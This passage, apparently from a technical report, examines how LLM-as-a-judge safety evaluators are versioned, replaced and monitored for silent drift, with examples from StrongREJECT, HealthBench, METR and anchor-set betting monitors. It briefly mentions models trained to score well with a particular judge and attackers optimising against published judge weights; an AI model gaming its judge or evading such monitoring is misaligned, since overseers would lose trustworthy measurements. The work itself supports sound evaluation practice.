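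## What counts as a new version of an evaluator?

An evaluator's version has to cover every step between the judged model's response and the published number. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives HealthBench scores with and without an adjustment for answer length. GPT-5.1 Instant leads GPT-5.3 Instant by 50.8 to 47.9 before the adjustment, and both score 49.6 after it. The grader's verdicts are the same in both cases, so the grader's name alone couldn't explain why the gap disappears.

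### The parts that can change

A change to an evaluator can alter its scores, its *interface* (what other software needs to run the evaluator and read its output), or only the evidence that its scores are valid.

| Part | Example of a change | What it can alter |
|---|---|---|
| Judge weights or hosted snapshot | The provider releases a newer snapshot | Scores |
| Prompt and rubric | The rubric defines "specific" more strictly | Scores, and the interface if the reply format changes |
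| Decoding settings | Temperature goes from 1 to 0 | Scores, mainly on borderline responses |
| Parser and fallback rule | The software sends unreadable verdicts to a person and no longer skips them | Scores, and the number of responses that have one |
| Aggregation | One harmful attempt now counts as a failure | The headline score, but no single verdict |
| Threshold | The cut-off moves from 0.5 to 0.7 | Verdicts and the headline score, but not the judge's raw output |
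| Correction | The team adjusts for answer length | The reported score, but not the raw one |
| Calibration set | People label new responses | The evidence, and any score corrected with those labels |
| Policy text | The policy forbids something it used to allow | Scores if the judge reads the policy, otherwise only the evidence |

Anything that alters the judge's verdicts also weakens the evidence, because the team measured the old version's error rates.

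New calibration labels can change a corrected score substantially, even though they leave every verdict the same. In the earlier constructed example of the Rogan-Gladen correction, a specificity of 0.80 gave a corrected rate of 14.3%. If the specificity estimated from new labels is 0.78, the corrected rate falls to 11.8%.

It helps to number the judge's model and prompt separately. *Who Drifted* (2026), which studies how to tell a change in a system from a change in its judge, does this in its experiments. One simulated update replaces the judge with a smaller model and keeps the prompt, while another keeps the model and makes the prompt stricter. The software raises an error if someone requests an unknown prompt version.

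The rescoring with the stricter prompt also depended on the provider's content filter, which few teams would think to record. The filter stopped the judge from scoring 3 of 1,498 items in one dataset, so those items kept their old scores. Three items hardly matter, but a filter would probably block many more in a safety evaluation. The average would then mix scores from two versions of the judge, and some of the worst responses would still have their old scores.

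### The N-X scheme

Inspect Evals, the UK AI Security Institute's open collection of more than 200 evaluation tasks, uses a simple scheme to number such changes. Under its *Task Versioning* rules, every task has a version such as 3-D.

The number, N, goes up when a change could make two results for the same model incomparable. Such changes include edits to the scoring logic, prompts or dataset, and bug fixes that affect results. The letter, X, goes up when a change could break someone's existing script, for example when a developer renames the parameter `max_toks` to `max_tokens`. A new optional parameter also counts, because a script that uses it would fail on older versions.

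New tasks start at version 1-A, and neither the number, N, nor the letter ever resets. A change that breaks comparability raises N, so 1-C becomes 2-C. If the update also includes the kind of change that raises the letter, 1-C becomes 2-D. Maintainers can raise N without showing that scores have moved, so a higher N is only a reason to read the changelog.

Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* describes two remedies for a change in N: *backfilling*, or rerunning older models on the new version, and *freezing*, or running new models on the old version. Its example uses illustrative scores for MLE-Bench, a machine-learning benchmark whose version 4-B raised the time limit for each sample to six minutes. GPT-4o gets 0.909 on version 3 and GPT-5 gets 0.955 on version 4, a gap of 4.6 points. Backfilling gives GPT-4o 0.920 on version 4 and reduces the gap to 3.5 points. Freezing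 gives GPT-5 0.940 on version 3 and reduces the gap to 3.1 points. Between a quarter and a third of the apparent improvement came from the new version. In a real evaluation, standard errors as large as the example's, 4 to 7 points, would hide all of these gaps.

Backfilling costs less when only the judge has changed, because the new judge can score saved responses without anyone running the older models again.

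### StrongREJECT's changelog

Inspect Evals lists two February 2026 changes to its version of StrongREJECT. On 12 February, version 1.0.1 fixed how the task chooses a judge when a user sets the parameter `judge_llm` to None. On 16 February, version 2-A moved the task to the N-X scheme.

These numbers are a poor guide to whether the scores changed. The 2 in 2-A comes from the migration, and the entry lists no change to scoring. The fix four days earlier could change which model graded the responses, yet it received the smallest possible version increase under the old scheme. Under the N-X rules it should raise N. Its practical effect is probably small, because the default judge is GPT-4o and the fix only affects people who set None. Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy* uses what appears to be the same fix to show contributors how to format an entry, and labels it 2-B, which would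 make it purely an interface change. The label may be made up for the example, but a maintainer could plausibly file a change of judge as a technical detail.

After the fix, None makes the task use the "grader role" fallback of Inspect, the software framework on which the collection runs. According to Inspect's *Model Grading*, the framework's built-in graders use the model named in the task if there is one, then any model the user has assigned to the grader role, and otherwise the model being judged. If StrongREJECT's fallback works the same way, a user who sets None without assigning a grader will have each model grade its own answers. A comparison of five models would then use five different judges under one version number. A task's author can prevent this in Inspect by making the grader role compulsory, so that a run with no assigned grader stops with an error.

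### Where the version number stops helping

For tasks with a judge, a shared task version is not enough to make the results in two logs comparable, although Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* says it is. One team can run StrongREJECT with GPT-4o as the judge and another with a small open model, and both logs will show version 2. In Gao's test of four judges, the attack success rate on identical responses ranged from 3% to 53%.

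The judge can also change when nobody edits anything. StrongREJECT's default judge is `openai/gpt-4o`, a name that doesn't specify a dated version. *MOSS* (2026), a framework for monitoring search and recommendation systems, lists unannounced changes to the model behind such a name as one of its main long-term risks. The judge's behavior also depends on the provider's default settings, which Inspect's built-in graders use unless the user sets others. These defaults often mean a temperature of 1.0 and no fixed seed.

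An update to the framework can have the same effect. When several models grade a response, Inspect used to accept the most common grade, but now it accepts a grade only if more than half of the models give it. Suppose two of four graders mark an answer correct, one marks it incorrect and one gives partial credit. Inspect would have scored this answer as correct before the update but now leaves it unscored, even though the task's own files haven't changed.

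The logs contain most of what someone needs to find these differences. The table uses the fields that Inspect documents.

| Change | Should N go up? | Where to look in the log |
|---|---|---|
| The maintainers edit the rubric | Yes | Task version |
| A user chooses another judge with `judge_llm` | No | Task arguments, which include defaults |
| A user assigns another model to the grader role | No | Model roles |
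| A framework update changes how graders' votes combine | Only if the task's maintainers notice | Package versions |
| A user edits the grading prompt locally | No | Git revision, with a flag for uncommitted changes |
| A backup model answers in place of the judge | No | Model fallbacks for each sample |
| The provider changes the model behind a name | No | Possibly the raw responses |

The flag for uncommitted changes shows that someone edited a file but not what they edited. A team that changes its grading prompt should therefore commit the change before the run.

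The provider's changes are the hardest to trace. According to Inspect's *Log Files*, the software by default keeps the full request and response for only the first few calls to each model, plus any calls that fail. It also keeps the provider's ID for each response, which would help the provider look up a call but doesn't identify the weights that produced the response. Some providers include an exact snapshot name in their responses, so a team with a hosted judge should turn on full logging to record it. The team would still have to trust that the provider changes nothing else under that name.

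People sometimes correct individual scores after a run. Inspect keeps the original score along with the editor's name and reason, so later readers can tell which scores were edited and which came from the evaluator.

### Three versions of one judge prompt

A new prompt can reverse a result even when the judge's weights stay the same. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, Zhu studied outputs that had to follow a three-section format. Three judge models each scored outputs from the other two providers, giving six pairings with eight outputs each, or 48 in total. The rubric had five dimensions and a maximum score of 10.

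Most of the study concerns the prompts that produced the outputs. When these prompts only implied the required format instead of stating it, the number of outputs that broke the format rose from 8 to 34 out of 48, and the average score fell from 7.69 to 2.75. These figures all come from one baseline version of the judge prompt.

For a single pairing, Zhu also compared three versions of the judge prompt. ChatGPT scored the same eight Gemini outputs each time.

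| Judge prompt | Outputs judged to break the format | Average score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| v0 | 8 of 8 | 0.0 |
| v1 | 0 of 8 | 8.0 |
| v2 | 0 of 8 | 10.0 |

Eight outputs and one judge are far too few to estimate how much prompt edits usually matter. But a change from every output to none is unlikely to be random variation. The prompts seem to set different criteria for the three-section format, and we can't tell from the scores which prompt was right.

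This also makes the study's main result less certain. If v0 is the baseline prompt, as its number suggests, then 8 of the 34 broken outputs come from this pairing. Switching to v1 for this pairing alone would reduce the total to 26, lowering the rate from 71% to 54%. The other five pairings might change as well.

Zhu recommends keeping the judge's version fixed, trying a new prompt on a small scale first, and deciding in advance when to go back to the old one. Zhu also advises against pooling scores from different judge prompts. Averaging the v0 and v2 scores would give 5.0, which isn't the average for these outputs under either prompt. A team that keeps only its final scores can't make this comparison. Zhu could because the study kept the original outputs and stored each judge's scores separately.

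### What developers disclose

In its August 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with the new ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change. The card therefore includes scores for some earlier models. This is a good way to support a comparison, but the scores come from the latest versions of those models. If an older model's score differs from its score at launch, a reader can't tell whether the model or the evaluator changed.

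The GPT-5.5 Instant card, from May, is more precise about two categories. OpenAI renamed "violence" to "gore" and states that the evaluation is the same. It also merged "harassment" and "hate" into one evaluation. In N-X terms, the new name is an interface change, since a script that looks for "violence" would fail, and the merger is a comparability break. In a hypothetical example, a model that passes 95% of 300 hate prompts and 85% of 100 harassment prompts would pass 92.5% of the merged set. Compared with the old hate score, that would look like a drop of 2.5 points, although the model's answers were the same.

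The May card also uses a new implementation of HealthBench, for which OpenAI recalculated older models' scores. GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant have identical scores in the May and August cards on all four HealthBench variants, both raw and adjusted, so readers can probably combine the two HealthBench tables despite the general warning. A version number for each evaluation would let them confirm this.

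Neither card names the grader for the disallowed-content tests. For a test of gender bias, OpenAI names GPT-4o as the grader and reports that its ratings were consistent with human ratings, but gives no snapshot date.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang et al., 2025) proposes a standard format for reporting the context of an evaluation. An audit card covers who carried out the evaluation, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the organisers chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. It also includes justifications, assumptions and limitations.

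Its most useful addition for a judge would be *obsolescence criteria*, a list of the changes that would make a result out of date. Staufer and colleagues found no such criteria in the 20 reports on frontier models they examined. The newest report is from February 2025, so practice may have improved since. Their own checklist has an item for the exact version of the system under evaluation but none for the version of the grader. A team could complete every item and still leave readers unable to tell whether two scores came from the same judge.

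### Open weights or a hosted judge?

A team that downloads an open-weight judge can keep the file and hash it, which identifies the judge as precisely as a commit hash identifies a simulation code. The team also needs to save the inference software and its settings, because the same weights can give slightly different outputs on another system.

The retirement of a hosted judge is a particular problem for the freezing method, because installing an old version of Inspect Evals restores the old prompt and parser but not a model that the provider has withdrawn. Before the retirement date, the team can have the replacement judge score saved responses that the old judge has already scored. After that date, nobody can use the old judge to score a new model's responses.

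Quality is harder to compare. Hosting gives a team access to models that are too large for its own computers or whose developers don't release the weights. But hosted judges also vary in quality. GPT-5.6 Sol held up well against the policy rewrites described earlier, while an apology easily changed GPT-4 Turbo's judgments. The team has to test the available judges on its own kind of responses.

A more accurate judge may still be the wrong choice for tracking a model over time. In a hypothetical example, a team scores 1,000 responses each month, 900 of them harmless. An open-weight judge wrongly flags 10% of the harmless responses, or 90 a month. A hosted judge wrongly flags 5%, or 45, until an unannounced update raises this to 8%, or 72. If both judges catch every harmful response, the hosted judge's overall flag rate is closer to the true rate of harmful responses in both months. But its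 flag rate rises by 2.7 percentage points even though the judged model has not changed, while the open-weight judge's rate stays the same.

For a long series of comparisons, a stored open-weight judge is therefore the better default if it passes validation. A hosted judge makes more sense for a single evaluation with fresh human labels, where current accuracy matters most. However, publishing the weights lets attackers and developers optimise against the exact judge.

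### A version record

The hypothetical company that compares three chatbots in the earlier example could keep the following record next to its domain statement. The record does for a judge what CosmoPower's packaging prescription does for a surrogate. All the entries are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 3-B, evidence 2, from 1 October 2026 |
| Policy | Consumer harm policy, revision 4, full text attached |
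| Human labels | Two raters per response, with a third if they disagree |
| Judge | Open-weight model with 27 billion parameters; hash of the weights; name and version of the inference software |
| Prompt and rubric | Judge prompt 7, which includes the full policy |
| Decoding | Temperature 0, seed 42, at most 300 tokens |
| Parser and fallback | Reads the last score in the reply; retries once, then sends the response to a person |
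| Threshold | Flags a harm score of 0.5 or more |
| Aggregation | One response per request; share of responses flagged, by slice |
| Correction | Rogan-Gladen, with separate error rates for each slice; raw rate also published |
| Calibration set | Set 2: 270 harmful and 540 harmless responses from September 2026 |
| Saved data | All responses, judge replies, and scores before and after correction |
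| Obsolete if | The policy changes, a chatbot has a new version, or spot labels put a slice below its accuracy limit |

The "evidence" number is an addition to the N-X scheme, which has no place for a change that affects only validity. The record's history shows how the three parts work:

- **1-A to 2-A:** The company replaced judge prompt 6 with prompt 7 to match revision 4 of the policy. Old and new scores are not comparable.
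- **2-A to 2-B:** A developer renamed the output field "unsafe" to "flagged". All scores remain comparable.
- **2-B to 3-B:** Calibration set 2 replaced set 1. Raw rates remain comparable, and the company recalculated the corrected rates for its saved responses.
- **Evidence 1 to 2:** A second group of raters relabelled 100 calibration responses and agreed with 95 of the labels. The company kept the original labels, so no score changed.

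Software can compute a hash of the policy and every setting, from the judge to the calibration set, and save it with each score. If two scores have different hashes, someone needs to explain the difference before anyone compares the scores. If the company moved to a hosted judge, matching hashes would show only that it had requested the same model both times.

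## What happens to scores when the judge is replaced, and how can a silent change be detected?

When a model's score changes after the judge is replaced, the new judge may be more accurate or have different biases, or the software may read its replies differently. The score alone can't show which of these happened. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, call this "evaluator-replacement ambiguity". A version record shows that the judge has changed, but measuring the effect requires both judges' verdicts on the same responses.

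### Are newer and larger judges better?

Yang and colleagues compared eight judges: four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. On three of their four datasets, the judge picks the better of two answers. On the fourth, it grades single answers on a three-level scale. None of the datasets is specifically about safety.

The clearest improvement came from replacing Qwen3 1.7B with Qwen3 4B. On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs that includes answers designed to mislead judges, accuracy rose from 0.463 to 0.617. Accuracy also rose on a sample from Chatbot Arena. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring models, only these two remained significant after a Holm correction, which adjusts for running many tests. Guessing would score 0.5 on LLMBar, so the result there mostly shows that the smallest model was a very bad judge. On a third dataset, PandaLM,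 the 32B model did no better than the 1.7B model, scoring 0.769 against 0.779, a difference well within the margin of error.

No accuracy change between adjacent MiniMax releases was statistically significant, and none exceeded 2.2 percentage points. This is weak evidence that the releases are interchangeable. On LLMBar, 2.2 points is nine verdicts, so the test could easily miss a real difference of that size. The tests also compare accuracy, and two equally accurate judges can make different mistakes. If one is too harsh on a particular model and the other is too lenient, that model's score will change when the team switches judges.

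Better judges can still change their verdicts when the order of the answers changes. When Yang and colleagues reversed the order of the two answers, MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts on LLMBar, compared with 32% for Qwen3 1.7B. A team that replaces a judge of paired answers should therefore show every pair to the old and new judges in both orders. Otherwise, the team could mistake a change in the judge's bias toward the first answer for a change in the models being compared.

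### Do juries make replacement safer?

A team might hope that a panel of judges, or *jury*, will be more accurate than one judge and less sensitive to replacing any member. A majority vote is more accurate than a single judge if each judge is right more than half the time and their errors are independent. For example, if three such judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority verdict is right 89.6% of the time.

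Yang and colleagues formed juries by sampling one judge several times. On LLMBar, the correlation between the votes' errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. In the constructed example, a correlation of 0.7 lowers the jury's accuracy from 89.6% to about 80.5%, so the two extra votes add about half a point to a single vote's accuracy. A formula that allows for correlation predicted the real juries' accuracy to within two points, while the usual formula, which assumes independent votes, was typically off by eight or nine.

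Their own illustration is less convincing. Qwen3 1.7B's accuracy on LLMBar rose from 0.463 with one vote to 0.475 with three and 0.482 with five. But extra independent votes make a judge less accurate if it is wrong more than half the time, and three would have reduced this one's accuracy to about 0.44. The MiniMax juries are a fairer test of whether voting helps a competent judge.

Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their members' errors were independent. If all the members of a jury are copies of one hosted model, a single update by the provider changes them all.

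Yang and colleagues also had pairs of judges debate their verdicts for up to three rounds. When Qwen3 1.7B debated GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 31.7 points between the first round and the final verdict. But the software recorded any first-round verdict it couldn't parse as a vote for answer A and didn't save the original reply, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from the parser. The debates may also have mostly let the weaker judge adopt the stronger one's answer, since Qwen3 4B and GLM-5.1 together reached an accuracy of 0.897, while GLM-5.1 alone scored 0.900.

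### Which way do scores move?

Newer models have a reputation as harsher judges. Zhang and Yang (2026) tested this in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* by having old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals. They report changes in the average score in standard deviations (SD).

| Change of judge | Change in average score | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
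| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 37% of the top-scoring proposals dropped out of the top group |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter, which may be chance | Weak proposals lost marks and strong ones gained them |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 93% of proposals received the same score |

The averages hide the most serious changes. Gemma's average barely moved because its lower scores for weak proposals largely offset its higher scores for strong ones. Mistral's new version gave almost every proposal the same score, although it still wrote different comments about each one and its lists of defects still distinguished good proposals from bad ones. On a dashboard that showed only the average, this judge would look somewhat more lenient, even though its scores had become nearly useless.

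The Mistral failure also depended on the task, since the new version had no such problem with code reviews. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in scores.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found shifts in both directions even within one model family. On 977 Brazilian practice-exam essays scored out of 1,000, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave scores 45 points higher on average than Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.6 gave scores 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5. Three other changes of judge moved the average by −19, −71 and +125 points. Both studies were preregistered, which makes selective reporting less likely. Their data are essays and research proposals rather than safety data, but the results show that newer judges aren't always stricter.

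### Bridging old and new scores

*Bridging* means having the old and new judges score the same archived responses and comparing their verdicts on each one. Suppose a team has 1,000 archived responses. The old judge flagged 120 as harmful, and the new one flags 150.

| | New judge flags | New judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge flagged | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Old judge passed | 60 | 820 | 880 |
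| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The new judge added 60 flags and removed 30. If both judges had the same overall tendency to flag, additions and removals would be about equally common. McNemar's test measures how far they are from an even split:

(added − removed)² / (added + removed) = (60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10

A value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, and a value of 10 less than 0.2% of the time. The new judge's flagged rate is therefore almost certainly higher, by between 1 and 5 percentage points. A test that treated the two sets of verdicts as coming from different responses would give 3.85, which is barely significant. Pairing the verdicts helps because it removes the differences between responses.

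McNemar's test detects a change in the overall rate of flags, but it can miss a new judge that flags different responses at a similar rate. If none of the new judge's 150 flags matched the old judge's 120, the statistic would be (150 − 120)² / 270 = 3.3, which isn't significant. The team should report the number of changed verdicts along with the test. The ordinary test also understates the uncertainty when verdicts on related responses change together, as they may if the archive has ten responses to each of 100 prompts. Resampling whole prompts gives a more accurate margin of error.

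Some verdicts would change even if the same judge ran twice. To measure this, Zhang and Yang had every judge score the proposals a second time, then looked at the highest-scoring 30%. Switching versions replaced more of this group than rerunning the same version did, by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. A team can make the same comparison only while it still has access to the old judge.

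Bridging shows how the judges differ, but human labels are needed to show which one is right. To compare the judges' accuracy, people have to read only the 90 responses on which the verdicts changed, because the judges are either both right or both wrong about each of the others. This costs about $166 at StrongREJECT's rate. Suppose people find that 20 of the 60 added flags are correct and that 25 of the 30 removed flags were false alarms. Each judge is then right about 45 of the disputed responses, so they are equally accurate, but the new judge catches 15 more harmful responses and raises 15 more false alarms.

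### Re-score, convert or start again?

After bridging, a team's best option for its older scores is usually to re-score the archive with the new judge. This is the cheaper form of backfilling described earlier, and it doesn't require the old judge. The team should also keep the old scores, because people may have made decisions based on them.

Re-scoring works only if the team saved the responses, and it can't undo selections based on the old judge's scores. For a Best-of-N attack, the archive may contain only the response selected using the old judge from up to 10,000 attempts. The new judge can score that response but not the discarded ones, so the attack may look weaker than it would if the new judge had been used for the selection.

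If the responses are gone, the team can *fit a conversion* from old scores to new ones. In the bridging example, the new judge flagged 75% of the responses that the old judge had flagged (90 of 120) and 6.8% of those it had passed (60 of 880). For an earlier month with an old rate of 20%, the estimated new rate is

0.75 × 20% + 0.068 × 80% = 20.5%

Adding the three-point difference from the bridging sample would have given a better estimate, 23%. That estimate still depends on the earlier month's responses being similar to the 1,000 in the sample.

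Converting a judge's scores to the human scale can correct their average while leaving individual scores badly wrong. Sunkavalli fitted such conversions on human-marked essays. Without conversion, the judges' typical error was 191 points out of 1,000. Adding a constant fitted on 100 essays reduced it to 160, and fitting a straight line reduced it to 154. A more flexible method, which matches each percentile of the judge's scores to the same percentile of the human marks, reduced it only to 178. In the simulations, fitting a new constant for Sonnet 4.6 removed its apparent 133-point drop on average, although any one fit could be off by about 13 points.

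At a pass mark of 600, however, Amazon's Nova Lite still gave the wrong pass/fail result for 26% of essays after the constant was applied. Zhang and Yang had a similar result with Qwen and Gemma, where a straight-line conversion from old to new scores explained less than 8% of the variation in how much individual proposals' scores changed. For safety work, a converted rate may be good enough for a trend line, but a team shouldn't use converted scores to decide whether a particular response is harmful.

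Zhang and Yang propose a sequence of checks for choosing between these options:

1. If more than half of the new scores are identical, or the new judge barely separates good items from bad ones, don't use it.
2. If the old and new judges rank items less consistently than either judge does when it runs twice, re-score the archive or keep the old judge.
3. If neither problem appears but more than 10% of items cross a decision threshold, fit a conversion.

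They set these limits after seeing most of their data, so the exact numbers need independent testing. Even the Qwen change requires re-scoring under the second check, although they describe it as mainly a shift in the average. This is another reason to prefer re-scoring when the responses are available.

The remaining option is to *start a new series* and make no comparison across the break. OpenAI's general warning about comparing scores between system cards has this effect for any model OpenAI doesn't retest. Starting a new series is the honest choice if the old responses are lost and there is no overlap for fitting a conversion. A team that knows about the change in advance can run both judges for a few months so that the two series overlap.

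### METR's restated time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has revised its widely used *time horizon* series twice in 2026. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Software scores the tasks automatically, so no learned judge changed, but the revisions raise the same questions about how old scores relate to new ones.

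In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and moved from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect. It re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while one GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Estimates mostly rose for recent models and fell for older ones, so the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days.

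The tasks and the software had changed at the same time, so METR ran five models on the old tasks with both kinds of software. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria. METR concluded that the software explained a relatively small share of the overall change and that the new tasks and random variation explained most of it. This comparison works like bridging, except that the software changes instead of the judge.

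METR joined its old estimates for pre-2023 models to the new series. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days both before and after the revision, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the earliest points are the same in both versions.

In March, METR (2026) explained a correction to its statistical model. The old calculation included a penalty that made each AI model's estimated success rate fall too gradually as tasks got longer. Removing the penalty reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on those of earlier models. The correction changed only METR's analysis, so the models didn't have to attempt the tasks again.

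METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, keeps the original series separate from the January one and lists the correction in a dated log. But the current series kept the name "Time Horizon 1.1" after the correction, so anyone who quotes a figure from it needs to give the date as well as the version. Under Inspect Evals' rules, a correction that changes results would have raised the version number.

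### Checking for a silent change

A team can link the scores of two judges only if it knows that one has replaced the other. To detect unannounced changes, it can keep an *anchor set*, a fixed set of human-labeled responses, and have the current judge score it regularly.

A small set can be enough to detect a change if scores have many levels. In Sunkavalli's simulations, a paired test on 20 essays detected each of the four largest version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points out of 1,000, took about 100 essays. Yes-or-no verdicts carry less information. A team would need about 780 responses to have an 80% chance of detecting the three-point rise in the constructed bridging example.

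The anchor set should also resemble the responses in the real evaluation. Zhang and Yang tested a switch from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 on 48 anchors, some of them chosen for being clearly good or clearly flawed. The new judge was stricter by 0.45 SD on the anchors and by 0.73 SD on a larger pool. Among the anchors, 12.5% of proposals crossed a decision threshold, compared with 33% in the pool. With Gemma, the anchors overstated the shift instead of understating it.

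Frequent testing also makes false alarms more likely. If a team tests an unchanged judge every month and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. *Who Drifted*, which proposes a way to monitor judges continuously, simulated a standard test of recent anchor scores (a z-test), repeated after every new score. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing changed.

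### How betting can detect judge drift

In *Who Drifted*, a cheap judge scores everything a product produces and a stronger judge scores a sample. The main monitor combines both sets of scores, as in prediction-powered inference, and raises an alarm if quality seems to fall. The alarm could also go off because the stronger judge has become harsher, so a second monitor tracks that judge's scores on the anchors.

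In the main set-up, the strong judge scores one of 200 anchors, drawn at random, after every five items from the product. With all scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the software then calculates the gap between the judge and the human label:

gap = (judge's score − human label + 1) / 2

The gap is 0.5 when the judge and people agree exactly, and 0.625 when the judge gives 0.75 to an anchor that people rated 0.5. The monitor compares each gap with a baseline, which is the original judge's average gap over all the anchors. The judge doesn't have to agree with people, because the monitor detects only changes in the average disagreement. A decline in the product's quality can't affect the gap, because the product's responses aren't in the anchor set.

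The human labels don't affect the average change, because the new gaps and the baseline subtract the same labels. A team could therefore detect drift without labels by comparing new scores with the original judge's scores on the same anchors. The team needs the labels to find out whether the judge's scores are now closer to human judgments or further from them.

The monitor measures the evidence for a change by placing imaginary bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the next gap will be below the baseline. Each anchor multiplies the stake by

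1 + λ × (baseline − gap)

where λ is the size of the bet, which the software chooses using only earlier anchors. If the judge hasn't changed, this factor averages 1, so the stake has no tendency to grow. If the judge has become harsher, the gaps tend to fall below the baseline and the stake tends to grow. Another stake bets in the opposite direction to catch a more lenient judge.

A result called Ville's inequality limits false alarms. If the judge is unchanged, the probability that a stake ever reaches a value c is at most 1/c, however often the team looks. With R scoring criteria there are 2R stakes, so to keep the total false-alarm probability below α, the alarm threshold has to be

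2R / α

In one of the paper's two datasets, people rated responses on five criteria. With α = 0.1, the threshold is 2 × 5 / 0.1 = 100, so each of the ten stakes has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm.

Suppose the baseline is 0.50, every new gap is 0.40 and λ is 1.25. Each anchor then multiplies the stake by 1 + 1.25 × 0.10 = 1.125. The stake is 98.8 after 39 anchors and 111 after 40, which triggers the alarm. With one anchor for every five items, that is 200 items after the change. Real gaps vary, so some bets lose and detection usually takes longer for the same average shift.

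The software then combines the two monitors:

| Main monitor | Anchor monitor | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | No alarm | No drift |
| No alarm | Alarm | The judge changed |
| Alarm | Alarm before the main alarm or within the *guard window* after it | The judge changed |
| Alarm | No alarm by the end of the guard window | The product changed |

The guard window allows for an anchor alarm that comes later than the main alarm. With a window of 300 items, a main alarm at item 600 followed by an anchor alarm at item 850 would be attributed to a change in the judge. If the anchor alarm came at item 950, the software would wrongly attribute the main alarm to the product. A longer window makes this mistake less likely, but the team has to wait longer before it can attribute an alarm to the product.

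### How well does it work?

*Who Drifted* tested the method on streams of 1,200 items in which the judge changed after the first 300. In one test, a smaller Gemini model, 3.5 Flash, replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro. With 50 anchors and one anchor score for every 20 items, the monitor detected the change in 4 of 60 runs (7%). With 200 anchors and one score for every five items, it detected the change in all 60, typically about 500 items later.

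The frequency of scoring probably mattered more than the number of anchors. Between the change and the end of the stream, the judge scored only about 45 anchors in the sparse set-up and about 180 in the frequent one. A separate comparison in the paper gives the frequent set-up a detection rate of 97% instead of 100%, probably because it doesn't count two alarms that came before the change. On a second dataset, of summaries, the same set-up detected the change in 50 of 60 runs.

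The paper's text describes Gemini 3.5 Flash as uniformly more lenient on the first dataset, but the table shows that its average correctness score fell by 0.008, while the other four averages rose by 0.022 to 0.072. The inconsistency has little practical effect because the main monitor tolerates a fall of up to 0.05.

A judge that gives mostly higher scores is an easy case for attribution, though, because it is unlikely to trigger an alarm for falling quality. The harder test gave the original judge a stricter prompt, which lowered most scores. With a guard window of 300 items, the software correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset. Half of these runs also included a real decline in the product. On the summaries, where the stricter prompt lowered scores more, the software was correct in all 120 runs.

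An anchor monitor that is too slow can be misleading. In another test with a large artificial change in the judge, 50 anchors and one score for every 20 items, the software wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs. A team that trusted this result might have withdrawn a good model. The absence of an alarm is useful evidence that the judge has not changed only if the monitor is fast enough to detect the changes that matter.

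These results come from a single-author preprint that used ratings of general quality instead of safety data. All 60 runs in each test reuse stored scores from the same change of judge, so 60 detections out of 60 don't show that the method would catch 60 different changes. With stored scores, an unchanged judge also gives each anchor exactly the same score every time. A live judge may vary between calls, which would make the baseline slightly wrong. Over a long enough period, even a small baseline error could accumulate through the bets and cause a false alarm. Averaging several runs to set the baseline would reduce this risk.

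Detecting a change in safety verdicts would probably take more anchor scores. Suppose a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts, disagrees with people on 10% of anchors and starts flagging three percentage points more of the anchors. Even with the best possible bets, the stake would typically take about 670 anchor scores to reach 20, the threshold for a single criterion. At one anchor for every five responses, that is more than 3,300 responses. The method also pools all topics, so it could easily miss a change that affects only one kind of response, such as fraud advice in French.

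Human standards can also change. If a company changes its policy but keeps the same judge, the gaps stay the same and the anchor monitor raises no alarm, even though the judge now applies an outdated policy. If the company updates the judge to follow the new policy, the monitor may raise an alarm because the judge no longer matches the old labels. People therefore need to relabel the anchors and set a new baseline for the monitor whenever the policy changes.

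The software gives the same verdict, that the judge changed, whether the judge alone changed or the product changed too. To tell these cases apart, the team can have the current judge score saved responses from before and after the alarm. If the later responses still score worse, the product has probably declined as well.

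## Does a judge stay valid when the judged model changes?

A judge's error rates depend on both the judge and the responses it grades. A judge can therefore become unreliable when the judged model changes, even if the judge's weights, prompt and policy stay the same. Checks against an anchor set can miss this because the anchors are old responses and the new model writes different ones.

A new model can make a judge invalid in three ways. It may write kinds of response that nobody has labelled. It may be better at its task than the judge is at grading that task. Or it may share the judge's blind spots, because the two models are related or because its developer trained it to score well with that judge.

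### Responses outside the labelled domain

A judge's accuracy can depend on which model wrote the responses, as Schwinn and colleagues' tests of the HarmBench classifier showed.

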